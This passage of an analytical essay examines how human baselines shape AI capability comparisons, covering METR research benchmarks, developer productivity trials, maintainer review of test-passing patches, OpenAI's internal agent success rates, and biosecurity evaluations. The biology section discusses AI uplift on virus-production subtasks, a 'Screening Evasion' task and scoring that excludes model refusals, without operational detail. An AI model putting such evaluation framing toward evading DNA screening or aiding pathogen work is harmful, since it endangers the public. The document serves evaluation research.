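Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the experts, though a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking between experiments scored 2.11 and was also clearly ahead. On average, Opus 5.5 needed less than half the processor time to match the experts, but its final results were only 14% better. When returns diminish, a small difference in score can represent many hours of further experiments. The compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while the performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023.

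The crossover seen on RE-Bench does not appear here. When the researchers recalculated the results as if every attempt had stopped early, Opus 5.5's compute multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for any budget from 10 to 40 hours. On the four tasks for which they compared scores with spending, Opus 5.5 did better than people at lower cost throughout, so it has no measurable expenditure horizon. METR had written in July that agents lead on small budgets and trail on large ones. That fairly described the models it had tested, but by the autumn it no longer held for the best model on these tasks.

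### The best of several people

At least two experts, and three on average, attempted each TasteVal task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This makes the AI models look weaker than a comparison with the typical expert would. The size of the effect depends on how much experts differ. If their compute multipliers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If one standard deviation is a factor of two, the best expert would be 1.8 times as efficient as the typical one. Against the typical expert, Opus 5.5's multiplier would then be about 4 instead of 2.3, and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose multiplier is 0.59, would be roughly level with that expert.

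The factor of two is an assumption, although the researchers report large differences between people. With a doubling time of 3.0 months, a factor of 1.8 changes the date when AI catches up by only about two and a half months.

Some of the best attempts will have been lucky as well as skilful, whereas the models' results are averages over six attempts, in which good and bad luck tend to cancel. The baseline also combines different people, because the winner on one task didn't also attempt the other seven. There may be no single researcher who is as good as the baseline across all eight tasks. This makes the result for Opus 5.5 more impressive, and means that a model that scored slightly below 1, such as Opus 4.8, may already have been better than most of the experts.

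Other features favour the models, such as TasteVal's quick, reliable scoring, which much frontier research lacks. To test how much this matters, the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks and gave the models only a general description of the goal. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, although with four tasks neither fall is statistically significant. The experts didn't attempt this harder version, so the lower figures compare models that couldn't see their scores with experts who could. The experts would presumably have done worse too, and the multiplier would then have fallen by less.

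The researchers also classified the submitted solutions by originality. Of the experts' solutions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% changed a component. Neither people nor models submitted anything that counted as an invention. The strongest experts had a clear advantage in method because they first measured how much results varied from run to run and then ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

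### What the three designs equalise

| | RE-Bench | NanoGPT speedrun | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget that is equal for both sides | Working time | Dollars | Processor time |
| What people knew beforehand | Their field | The project itself | Their field, with 4–16 hours of new reading |
| Effect of orientation time | Uses up the human budget | Mostly outside the estimate | Uses almost none of the budget |
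| AI help for people | Allowed | Not controlled | For programming, but not for choosing or interpreting experiments |
| Source of the human figure | Timed attempts | Memories and an AI model's estimates | Best timed attempt on each task |

Giving people and AI equal working time helps answer questions about deadlines, but it ignores cost. Giving them equal budgets helps a laboratory decide whether to hire people or pay for AI. TasteVal gives them equal processor time, which helps show who makes better use of scarce computing power but leaves spending very unequal. An attempt cost an average of $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, mostly for the expert's time. The model might have done considerably better with 32 times as much money for thinking or repeated attempts.

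The people in the speedrun know their task best, but their performance is measured least well. TasteVal measured people directly, but could do so only on new tasks, which have no insiders. The lack of insiders probably explains some of the difference between Opus 4.8's results on the two. On TasteVal, where everyone started on a problem no one had worked on, it came close to the best experts. On the speedrun, which others had already worked on for nearly two years, it found a speedup equal to one or two typical human contributions. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from insiders' knowledge.

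### Judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update

All three designs depend on a score that software can calculate. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, also includes work that needs a human opinion. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks.

In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR researchers scored the designs. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, but the newest models had improved. METR calls Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Apparently a design can be around the bar without METR wanting to use it.

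The people in this task were judges, and they are about as well informed as judges could be, since they design evaluations for a living and know which ones METR lacks. Their verdict shows that the models can't yet supply METR with evaluations, but it doesn't show how the models compare with people in general. A capable machine-learning engineer from outside METR might also fail to design anything its staff found useful, so models and newcomers could be equally good at this task and both worse than insiders. Asking some outside engineers for designs, and mixing them with the models' designs before scoring, would show how models compare with newcomers.

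In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. People did the same work as the models, so this is a more ordinary human baseline. But philosophy has no objective measure like the speedrun's time, so what "worse" means depends on whose scores count as correct. If a group of philosophers sets the standard, other philosophers with similar training may agree with it more closely than a model does, even where the question is open. The gap would then be partly a difference in taste, and its size would depend on how much the human scorers agree with each other.

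Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. One reason is that checking them requires good judges. For the speedrun, a maintainer had to review a handful of changes from two models, and in an evaluation based entirely on expert opinion, an expert has to review every answer.

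## AI on real work at software projects and AI companies

In a trial METR ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use early-2025 AI tools than when they couldn't (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer; METR, 2026). The developers were experts who knew their projects well and were doing their ordinary work, so the trial compared AI-assisted work with a much more demanding human baseline than METR's contractors provide.

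### METR's trials with developers on their own projects

The trial measured uplift, the difference AI help makes to what people achieve. Developers chose their own tasks and described each one before starting. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for that task, and the developers recorded how long it took. Without randomization, developers could have kept AI for the tasks that suited it best, and the comparison would have reflected differences between the tasks as well as the effect of AI.

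Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, points out that the developers thought AI was speeding them up, even though they were slower with it. This is a reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

It is hard for an AI tool to speed up someone who already knows the code well. Suppose that asking the tool for a fix, waiting for it and checking it takes 36 minutes. A maintainer who could have made the fix herself in 30 minutes loses six minutes, while a contractor who would have needed five hours saves more than four hours. The contractor would probably take longer to check the fix, but he would still save a lot of time. The trial included only people like the maintainer, so its result was always little evidence about newcomers to a project. The result is now out of date even for maintainers, because the tools have improved.

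METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience, and the data covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

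METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one said he avoided issues that would take him 20 hours but AI only two. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had required him to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to refuse.

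Holding back a single task can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take four hours by hand and 10% less with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. AI cuts her total from 56 hours to 34.4, a saving of 39%. If she keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. It believes AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers and estimates a 20% speedup, using assumptions that deliberately lean high. The correction can't account for developers who run several agents at once and do unrelated work while they wait, because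 their hours can't be assigned to a single task.

METR recruited the new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. If deep knowledge of an old codebase was the main reason for the 2025 slowdown, these developers should have gained more from AI than the returning ones did. Their estimated gain was smaller, but the confidence intervals overlap so much, and the selection is so severe, that this is very weak evidence against the explanation.

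### Maintainers' review of solutions that pass the tests

Maintainers also know what their project will accept, which automated tests only partly capture. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes, for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

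The 296 patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since overtaken all five. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31 to check whether good patches were failing the tests, and found one such case among the 27 issues those 31 covered.

To measure how often maintainers reject acceptable code, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a corrected score of 50%.

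On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, and the maintainers would have merged their patches on about 21%. The correction raises the merge rate to about 31%, which is still little more than half the pass rate. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

Dividing by 0.68 is right if maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accept 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% implies that about 41% of the patches were good, rather than the 50% that dividing gives. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the human score and make the AI look worse. They also worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

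The human patches were finished work. The people who wrote them could usually revise them after reviewers commented, while each model had one try and no feedback. METR therefore says that it isn't comparing AI with humans under equal conditions, and it doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. It thinks better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. A closer comparison would use the first drafts that people submit, ideally with separate scores for regular contributors and newcomers. Newcomers' drafts would surely fail fairly often too, as one contractor's fix did in METR's repository comparison.

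Some of the rejections were about context. The maintainers counted ignoring a project's conventions as a code quality problem, and an author may ignore conventions because they never learned them. But the maintainers also rejected patches that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, which would be failures in any project. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more patches that passed without properly fixing the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality.

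METR found weak signs that the models were improving 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. The difference isn't statistically significant at the 5% level, and it shrinks to 4.1 points (with a standard error of 12.1) without GPT-5, the only model that wasn't the best on this benchmark when it was released.

### Agents' success on OpenAI's research tasks

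OpenAI has counted how often its coding agents succeed at tasks that its own staff give them. A report of 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gives these estimates of how often agents completed tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The human times for these tasks are estimates, as nobody at OpenAI timed a person doing them. According to its report of 6 September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted the tasks by estimated human time and used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded. The classifier left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated the method for November, so these other details may have changed.

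It is also unclear whose time OpenAI means by "human work". It could be that of a researcher who wrote the code or of a good engineer who joined last week. "Researcher" is also a loose term, since OpenAI uses it for everyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A task listed in this table as two hours might therefore take an insider two hours, or it might take an insider 20 minutes and someone else two hours.

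Success rates vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that required code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for some broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

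With differences this large, a change in what people delegate can move the average success rate even if the agents stay the same. If half the tasks are monitoring and half are writing code for running models, the average is 52%. If researchers come to trust the agents and the split becomes 30% monitoring and 70% code, the average falls to 41%. The mix can also shift towards easy work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement since March.

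METR's logistic formula can turn these four success rates into rough horizons. Using the geometric mean of each range of hours as the task length (2.8 hours and 5.7 hours), the curves give:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 18 months |

These estimates are rough, because each curve is fitted to only two points and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. But they show how much the horizon depends on the success rate chosen. Agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and kept the 80% horizon low, as with Claude Opus 4.5.

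An agent that fails more than half the time can still save work. Say a task takes a researcher *t* minutes, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and writing the request and checking the result take *c* minutes. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, the expected time with the agent is

c + (1 − p) · t

and the agent saves time whenever *p* · *t* is greater than *c*. For a three-hour task with a success rate of 46% and 30 minutes of instructions and checking, the expected time is 127 minutes, a saving of nearly an hour. On a half-hour task the October curve predicts a success rate of 73%, but the expected time is 38 minutes, so the researcher would do better to do it herself. The same arithmetic may lie behind some of the slowdown in METR's 2025 trial, if the developers used AI on jobs they could have finished quickly on their own.

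According to Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer assisted by a 2024 model. The engineer was hypothetical, so we don't know whether the researchers pictured a colleague who knew the project or a newcomer who would need weeks of explanation. People can also be wrong about how much AI helps them, as METR's 2025 trial showed.

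### Naam's comparison with METR's scale

Google published a chart much like OpenAI's when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, but the chart covers a single period and so shows no trend. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that the horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks and about nine minutes on Google's. By his calculation, horizons projected from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He concludes that the well-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work.

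Multiplying these figures out gives projected horizons of about 8.8 hours for OpenAI's models and 6.2 hours for Google's. METR didn't measure these horizons; Naam projects them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five-point increase on this index, so Naam can use a newer model's score to project its horizon.

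Replacing Naam's projections with Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon of four hours lowers the gap from 33 to 15 for OpenAI and from 41 to about 27 for Google. That probably lowers the gap too much, because OpenAI was using newer models in October. Faisal reports a work-week horizon for recent models, which provides another check. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and 80% horizons are still 4 to 11 times shorter, the 80% horizon is between 3.6 and 10 hours. Naam's figure of 8.8 hours is therefore plausible, but towards the top of that range.

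The gap is also smaller at 50% success. The October curve above has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes, and 40 hours is 18 times that. A manager who needs dependable results has good reason to care about the multiple of 33 at 80% success, but a single multiple can't describe the distance between the two scales.

### How much of the gap the choice of people could explain

OpenAI's researchers presumably know their own code as maintainers do, and METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the companies' hours are insiders' hours, dividing by the time ratio shows how much of the gap is left:

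| Time ratio | Remaining gap at OpenAI | Remaining gap at Google |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 13 | 16 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 18 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Even the largest measured ratio leaves a roughly twofold gap unexplained, and the ratio is probably lower for work that takes a contractor most of a day. A rough straight-line fit to METR's repository times, though unreliable, gives a ratio of about 2.5 for jobs of six to nine hours. If that is right, most of the gap has some other cause.

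All of this assumes that the companies' figures are the hours an insider would need, and they may not be. An AI classifier's estimate of how long "a human" needs for a task could easily be the time for a competent engineer without special knowledge of the codebase. Both scales would then use newcomers' hours, and the choice of people would explain none of the gap.

Agents can also fail because they lack context, for instance when they retry an approach that the team abandoned last year. Such failures shorten the agents' time horizon no matter whose completion times are used to measure task length.

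### Requests that nobody could fulfil

Workplace requests are often vaguer than benchmark tasks. Lee observes that it isn't always clear what needs doing, goals can change while people work, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did the job well. METR designs its tasks to avoid these problems.

Naam allows for this. He raised OpenAI's internal horizon to compensate for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools the agents use, and he says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. An 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to such requests, however. Suppose that on clear, feasible tasks a model has an 80% horizon of one hour, and that its curve has the same slope as the October curve for OpenAI. If some share of all requests is bound to fail whatever their length, the measured horizons shrink:

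| Requests bound to fail | Measured 80% horizon | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 8.1 hours |
| 5% | 39 minutes | 6.9 hours |
| 10% | 21 minutes | 5.8 hours |
| 15% | 7 minutes | 4.7 hours |
| 20% | None | 3.8 hours |

When one request in ten is hopeless, the 80% horizon falls by almost two thirds, while the 50% horizon falls by less than a third. When one in five is hopeless, no agent can have an 80% horizon, because it can't succeed more than 80% of the time even on the shortest tasks. So the correction for bad requests depends heavily on how common one thinks they are. A human researcher given the same hopeless requests would also fail at them, or would ask her colleague what he meant.

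If a reviewer rejects 10% of solutions that would have passed an automated test, the measured horizon drops just as it does when 10% of requests are hopeless. METR's maintainers rejected close to half of such solutions, even after the correction for human noise, and at that rate no model would reach 80% success on tasks of any length. But those were older models with one attempt each, and reviewers are presumably more lenient with a two-minute change than with a day's work. OpenAI's classifier may also have applied a laxer standard than a maintainer would. Even so, a modest difference in what counts as success could account for a good part of the gap.

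The selection of tasks could widen the gap or narrow it. Researchers may do quick, easy jobs themselves because explaining them to an agent takes longer. The short tasks left for agents would then be unusually awkward, which would lower the success rate at the task lengths that determine the 80% horizon. But researchers also have good reason to keep back work that they expect an agent to ruin, which would raise the agents' success rate. Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could also widen or narrow the gap. METR's own selection of tasks that software can score favours AI more clearly.

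Several combinations of these causes would produce a gap of about 33. If Naam's projection is too long by a factor of 2.2 and the time ratio is 5, the remaining factor of 3 is roughly what a 10% difference in acceptance would cause. If the companies' hours are newcomers' hours, the time ratio is 1, and the same projection error with a 17% difference in acceptance would also produce the gap. The published figures don't show which combination is right. Attributing the whole gap to METR's choice of people would require a time ratio of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google, about twice the highest ratio METR observed. It would also require differences in acceptance to contribute nothing, though METR's maintainers have shown that they are large.

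To measure how much the human baseline contributes, OpenAI could sample the requests its researchers gave to agents and pay two groups to do them by hand: researchers who know the code, and outside engineers with similar skills. Reviewers who didn't know whether a result came from an agent or a person could then judge all the results by the same standard. The outsiders' hours would place the tasks on METR's scale, and comparing them with the insiders' hours would give the time ratio. The number of requests that nobody could complete would show how many were hopeless.

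### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also argues that real work is falling further behind the projections. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The rough curves from March and October support this, with a doubling time of about a year and a half at 80%. At 50%, the doubling time is about five months, which is faster than METR's long-run figure of seven months and not much slower than the 3.6 months in recent reports. The gap at 80% could therefore widen even while AI progresses rapidly on long tasks, particularly if a steady share of requests is hopeless and limits how high the curve can go.

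The five-month figure is also uncertain, because it depends on four rounded percentages and the difficulty of the work researchers gave agents may have changed between March and October. The true doubling time is longer if the work got easier, and shorter if it got harder, as people tend to give harder work to an assistant that keeps improving.

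## Biology tests: specialists, generalists and novices as the comparison

In biology, an "expert baseline" can come from virologists who answered questions about their own speciality, or from molecular biologists who had to write programs for a laboratory robot. Neither baseline includes untrained people, even though AI developers have used both kinds of test when deciding how tightly to guard a model, partly because they worry that it could help untrained people do something catastrophic.

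### Specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test

The non-profit SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025, with questions on how to troubleshoot laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. About three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The experts answered questions in the areas they knew best. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the leading model in the original study beat 94% of the virologists even within their own sub-areas.

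Matching people to questions makes this a stronger baseline than most, because an influenza specialist loses no marks for knowing little about herpesviruses. SecureBio also matched people to questions for a related test on human pathogens. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a score of 31% on that test is above the median for biologists who answered questions tailored to their expertise.

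A score of 22% sounds dreadful for specialists, but the scoring is harsh. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. Suppose a question has seven statements and a person judges each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is *q*⁷, so a score can be turned back into a rough accuracy per statement:

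| | Whole questions right | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | 65% |
| Specialists | 22.2% | 81% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | 83% |
| Newest models in the Hindustan Times article | 55–61% | 92–93% |

By this measure, the specialists got about 80% of the statements right, and the models got more than 90%. The models are still well ahead, but the gap is less striking than the one between 22% and 61%.

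It also means that a modest improvement in the specialists' answers would raise their score a lot. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. A virologist whose experiment has failed would normally have days to think about it and would probably ask a colleague. If more time and a second opinion halved the specialists' errors, their accuracy per statement would rise from 81% to 90%, and their score from 22% to about 49%. Nobody knows whether the effect would be that large, but the specialists got 22% while working alone and quickly.

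The claim that models outdo virologists on these questions has some support from a comparison with teams, as well as from tests against virologists working alone. SecureBio and the Forecasting Research Institute compared OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, with five teams of virologists. The Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 matched the best team. The median respondent in the underlying study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, had not expected this until after 2030. The performance of specialists who have AI help themselves remains unmeasured, and that is the comparison a virology laboratory would care about.

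The baseline also applies only to the set of questions the specialists were given. Beam's developers tested their model only on the questions without images, leaving out 172 of the 279 they say the test contains. (The Hindustan Times article gives 322, so the test has presumably changed.) The specialists' 22% comes from the wider test, so it isn't a proper baseline for the text-only part, which could be easier or harder for people.

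### ABC-Bench's qualified generalists

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can carry out biological work on a computer. The agents had to design DNA fragments that fit together, write a program for a robot that moves liquids between tubes, and complete a more sensitive task called Screening Evasion.

The human baseliners had a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent experience in industry. They also needed at least one year of laboratory experience and two years of programming in Python. The researchers checked their CVs. The baseliners had up to five hours for each task, without AI help, and earned $200 for each one they finished. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

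| | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseliners | 12 | 13 | 9 |
| Their mean score | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Lowest model score | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Highest model score | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Models (of eight) that refused at least half the samples | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that every agent they tested outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. But they also report the share of baseliners each model beat, which shows roughly how the people scored. On Fragment Design, models that scored 0.70 to 0.75 beat 58% of the twelve baseliners, or seven people, and models that scored 0.76 to 1.00 beat eleven. So four people must have scored about 0.75, and one must have had full marks. Those five scores add up to about 4, which divided by twelve gives the published mean of 0.33, so the other seven people must have scored roughly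 zero.

The median expert therefore also scored roughly zero, so a model could beat that score by getting very little right. Screening Evasion looks similar, since the same reasoning shows that seven of the thirteen baseliners averaged at most 0.04. The mean of 0.33 on Fragment Design isn't typical of anyone who took the test, because it combines people who could do the task in this form with people who couldn't. The best person on that test did as well as the best model.

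Many qualified biologists scored zero, some because of mistakes in biological reasoning and others because of programming mistakes. The researchers had corrected simple slips, such as wrong indentation, before scoring. Liu and colleagues point out that an expert would more naturally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand than by writing a script. A biologist who designs fragments every week could therefore fail a version of the task that requires code.

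These people are experts in the ordinary sense, but their qualifications don't make them specialists in each task. The virology test gave people questions from their own sub-areas, whereas ABC-Bench required only a general background and gave everyone the same problems. Its entry requirements don't mention experience with this robot, for example, so a baseliner may have spent much of her five hours learning its commands. In the terms used for METR's baseliners, she is a low-context professional in biology and may be closer to a novice in laboratory automation.

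The pay may not have helped. The baseliners spent 175 hours on the tasks, using nearly all the time allowed for each attempt, so the $200 payment came to about $40 an hour, less than METR's basic rate for its contractors. They had to make a reasonable effort, but a better answer earned nothing extra. Liu and colleagues think feedback after the early tasks would have raised later scores, perhaps by persuading people to spend less time reading and more checking. They also say there is no consensus on who counts as an expert, and that other groups would perform differently.

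The model scores need interpretation too, because Liu and colleagues excluded every sample that a model refused to attempt. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on Fragment Design covers fewer than half of the task's samples. If refusals counted as failures, its score would be below 0.5. On Screening Evasion, three models refused every sample and a fourth refused over 90%, so the comparison with people on that task effectively covers four models.

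Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring what a model could do for somebody who got past its safeguards, but counting them as zero is closer to what an ordinary user would get. Leaving them out could also inflate a model's score if it refuses the more suspicious-looking samples and those are harder. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zero on one of their virology tasks, so scores from the two studies aren't quite comparable.

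The coding format is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a real robot, with a person passing error messages back to it, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. The models can therefore do the work, but it is much less clear how they compare with a specialist using her normal tools.

### Thresholds that concern untrained people

Some of the thresholds at which AI developers tighten their safeguards concern help to people with little or no training. In a test for such a threshold, a low human score is not a flaw, because the threshold concerns how much AI improves novices' performance.

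Such thresholds need to be defined carefully, because a high control-group score can make them impossible to reach. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a forum post, describes a trial in which Anthropic tested how far Claude Opus 4 could help with planning a biological attack. Anthropic set its threshold at a fivefold uplift, but the group without AI scored 25%. Five times 25% is 125%, so either the scale went above 100% or nobody could have crossed the threshold. In general, if the control group succeeds at a rate *c*, the largest possible uplift on a scale that stops at 100% is 1/*c*, which is 4 when *c* is 25% and 20 when it is 5%.

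A ratio also doesn't show how many more people gain an ability. Increases from 1% to 5% and from 15% to 75% are both fivefold, but the first means 4 more people in every 100 have the ability, and the second means 60 more.

A test that a model takes by itself can't show whether the model passes its skills on to the people who use it, so test scores can't replace a trial. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* takes models' test results against virologists as evidence that widely available AI can make work with viruses easier for anyone. The serious argument behind this is that risk has stayed low partly because few people have the skills, and a model that has them can share them with millions, but this depends on the model succeeding in passing them on.

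Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology to answer written questions from several biology tests, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. On the virology test, they scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while specialists scored 22.2%. On the human pathogen test, they scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while specialists scored 31.0%. These results show that AI can help novices a great deal with written questions.

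On a third test, of molecular biology techniques, the best model scored 49%, the experts 33%, and the novices 25%, even though the novices could consult several leading models. Novices with AI often did worse than the models alone, apparently because they didn't get the best answers out of the models or didn't trust them. So even when the work is done entirely on a screen, a model can outscore experts without helping novices match them.

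The headline result that novices with AI beat virologists also needs some qualification. The novices could spend up to an hour and a half on a question, at least three times as long as the specialists, so the two groups differed in time as well as in training and access to AI. The lead was small too, at 5.5 percentage points. The study used 60 virology questions with two participants each, and even if all 120 answers had come from novices with AI, the standard error would be about four points. The difference between novices with and without AI is much more certain.

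Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate across all the tests, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The 4.16 is an odds ratio. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Answering a question about an experiment is different from doing one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with minimal experience work in a laboratory over eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject, so they were new to laboratory work but not representative of the public.

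The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand. The tasks modelled parts of the work of producing a virus, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

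The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio between the groups is 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either hindering or helping people considerably.

Other results suggest that AI may have helped somewhat. In cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly misses statistical significance across all participants, but reaches it among those who attended nearly every session. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval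 from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1 (no effect). The researchers planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard calculation suggests that a trial would need around 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

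The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, but a fivefold uplift is much easier to detect. Both of the intervals above happen to end at 2.62, so if a developer's threshold were a fivefold uplift, this trial would be fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 stayed below it on these tasks.

### Why good test scores didn't carry over

Some of the models that did so well on written virology questions were of little use for finishing these tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is partly because experts write the questions in technical language, having already worked out which details matter and described them properly. A novice looking at a cloudy flask may not know what to ask. A virologist will also often notice when the model's answer is wrong, whereas a novice can lose a week by ordering the wrong material.

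The participants' behaviour fits this account. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Those who used AI more did no better in cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, people with AI lowered their opinion of how much it helped them, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

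But Hong and colleagues also found that the models frequently produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other participants, and those requests were correct about as often as theirs. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and concluded that the models often gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of practical know-how was not the only obstacle.

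If the novices failed because the models gave wrong advice, better models could fix the problem even if the novices were no more skilled, but they would help less if the novices couldn't handle the equipment or judge an answer. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, including on choices that the 2025 models got wrong. The null result is therefore a poor guide to current models, though accurate advice in a re-examined conversation doesn't show that a novice would complete the experiment.

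Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* and argue that inexperience in the laboratory is weak protection in any case. The trial partly supports them. Cell culture is reputed to depend on skills learned from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. However, very few completed all three core tasks.

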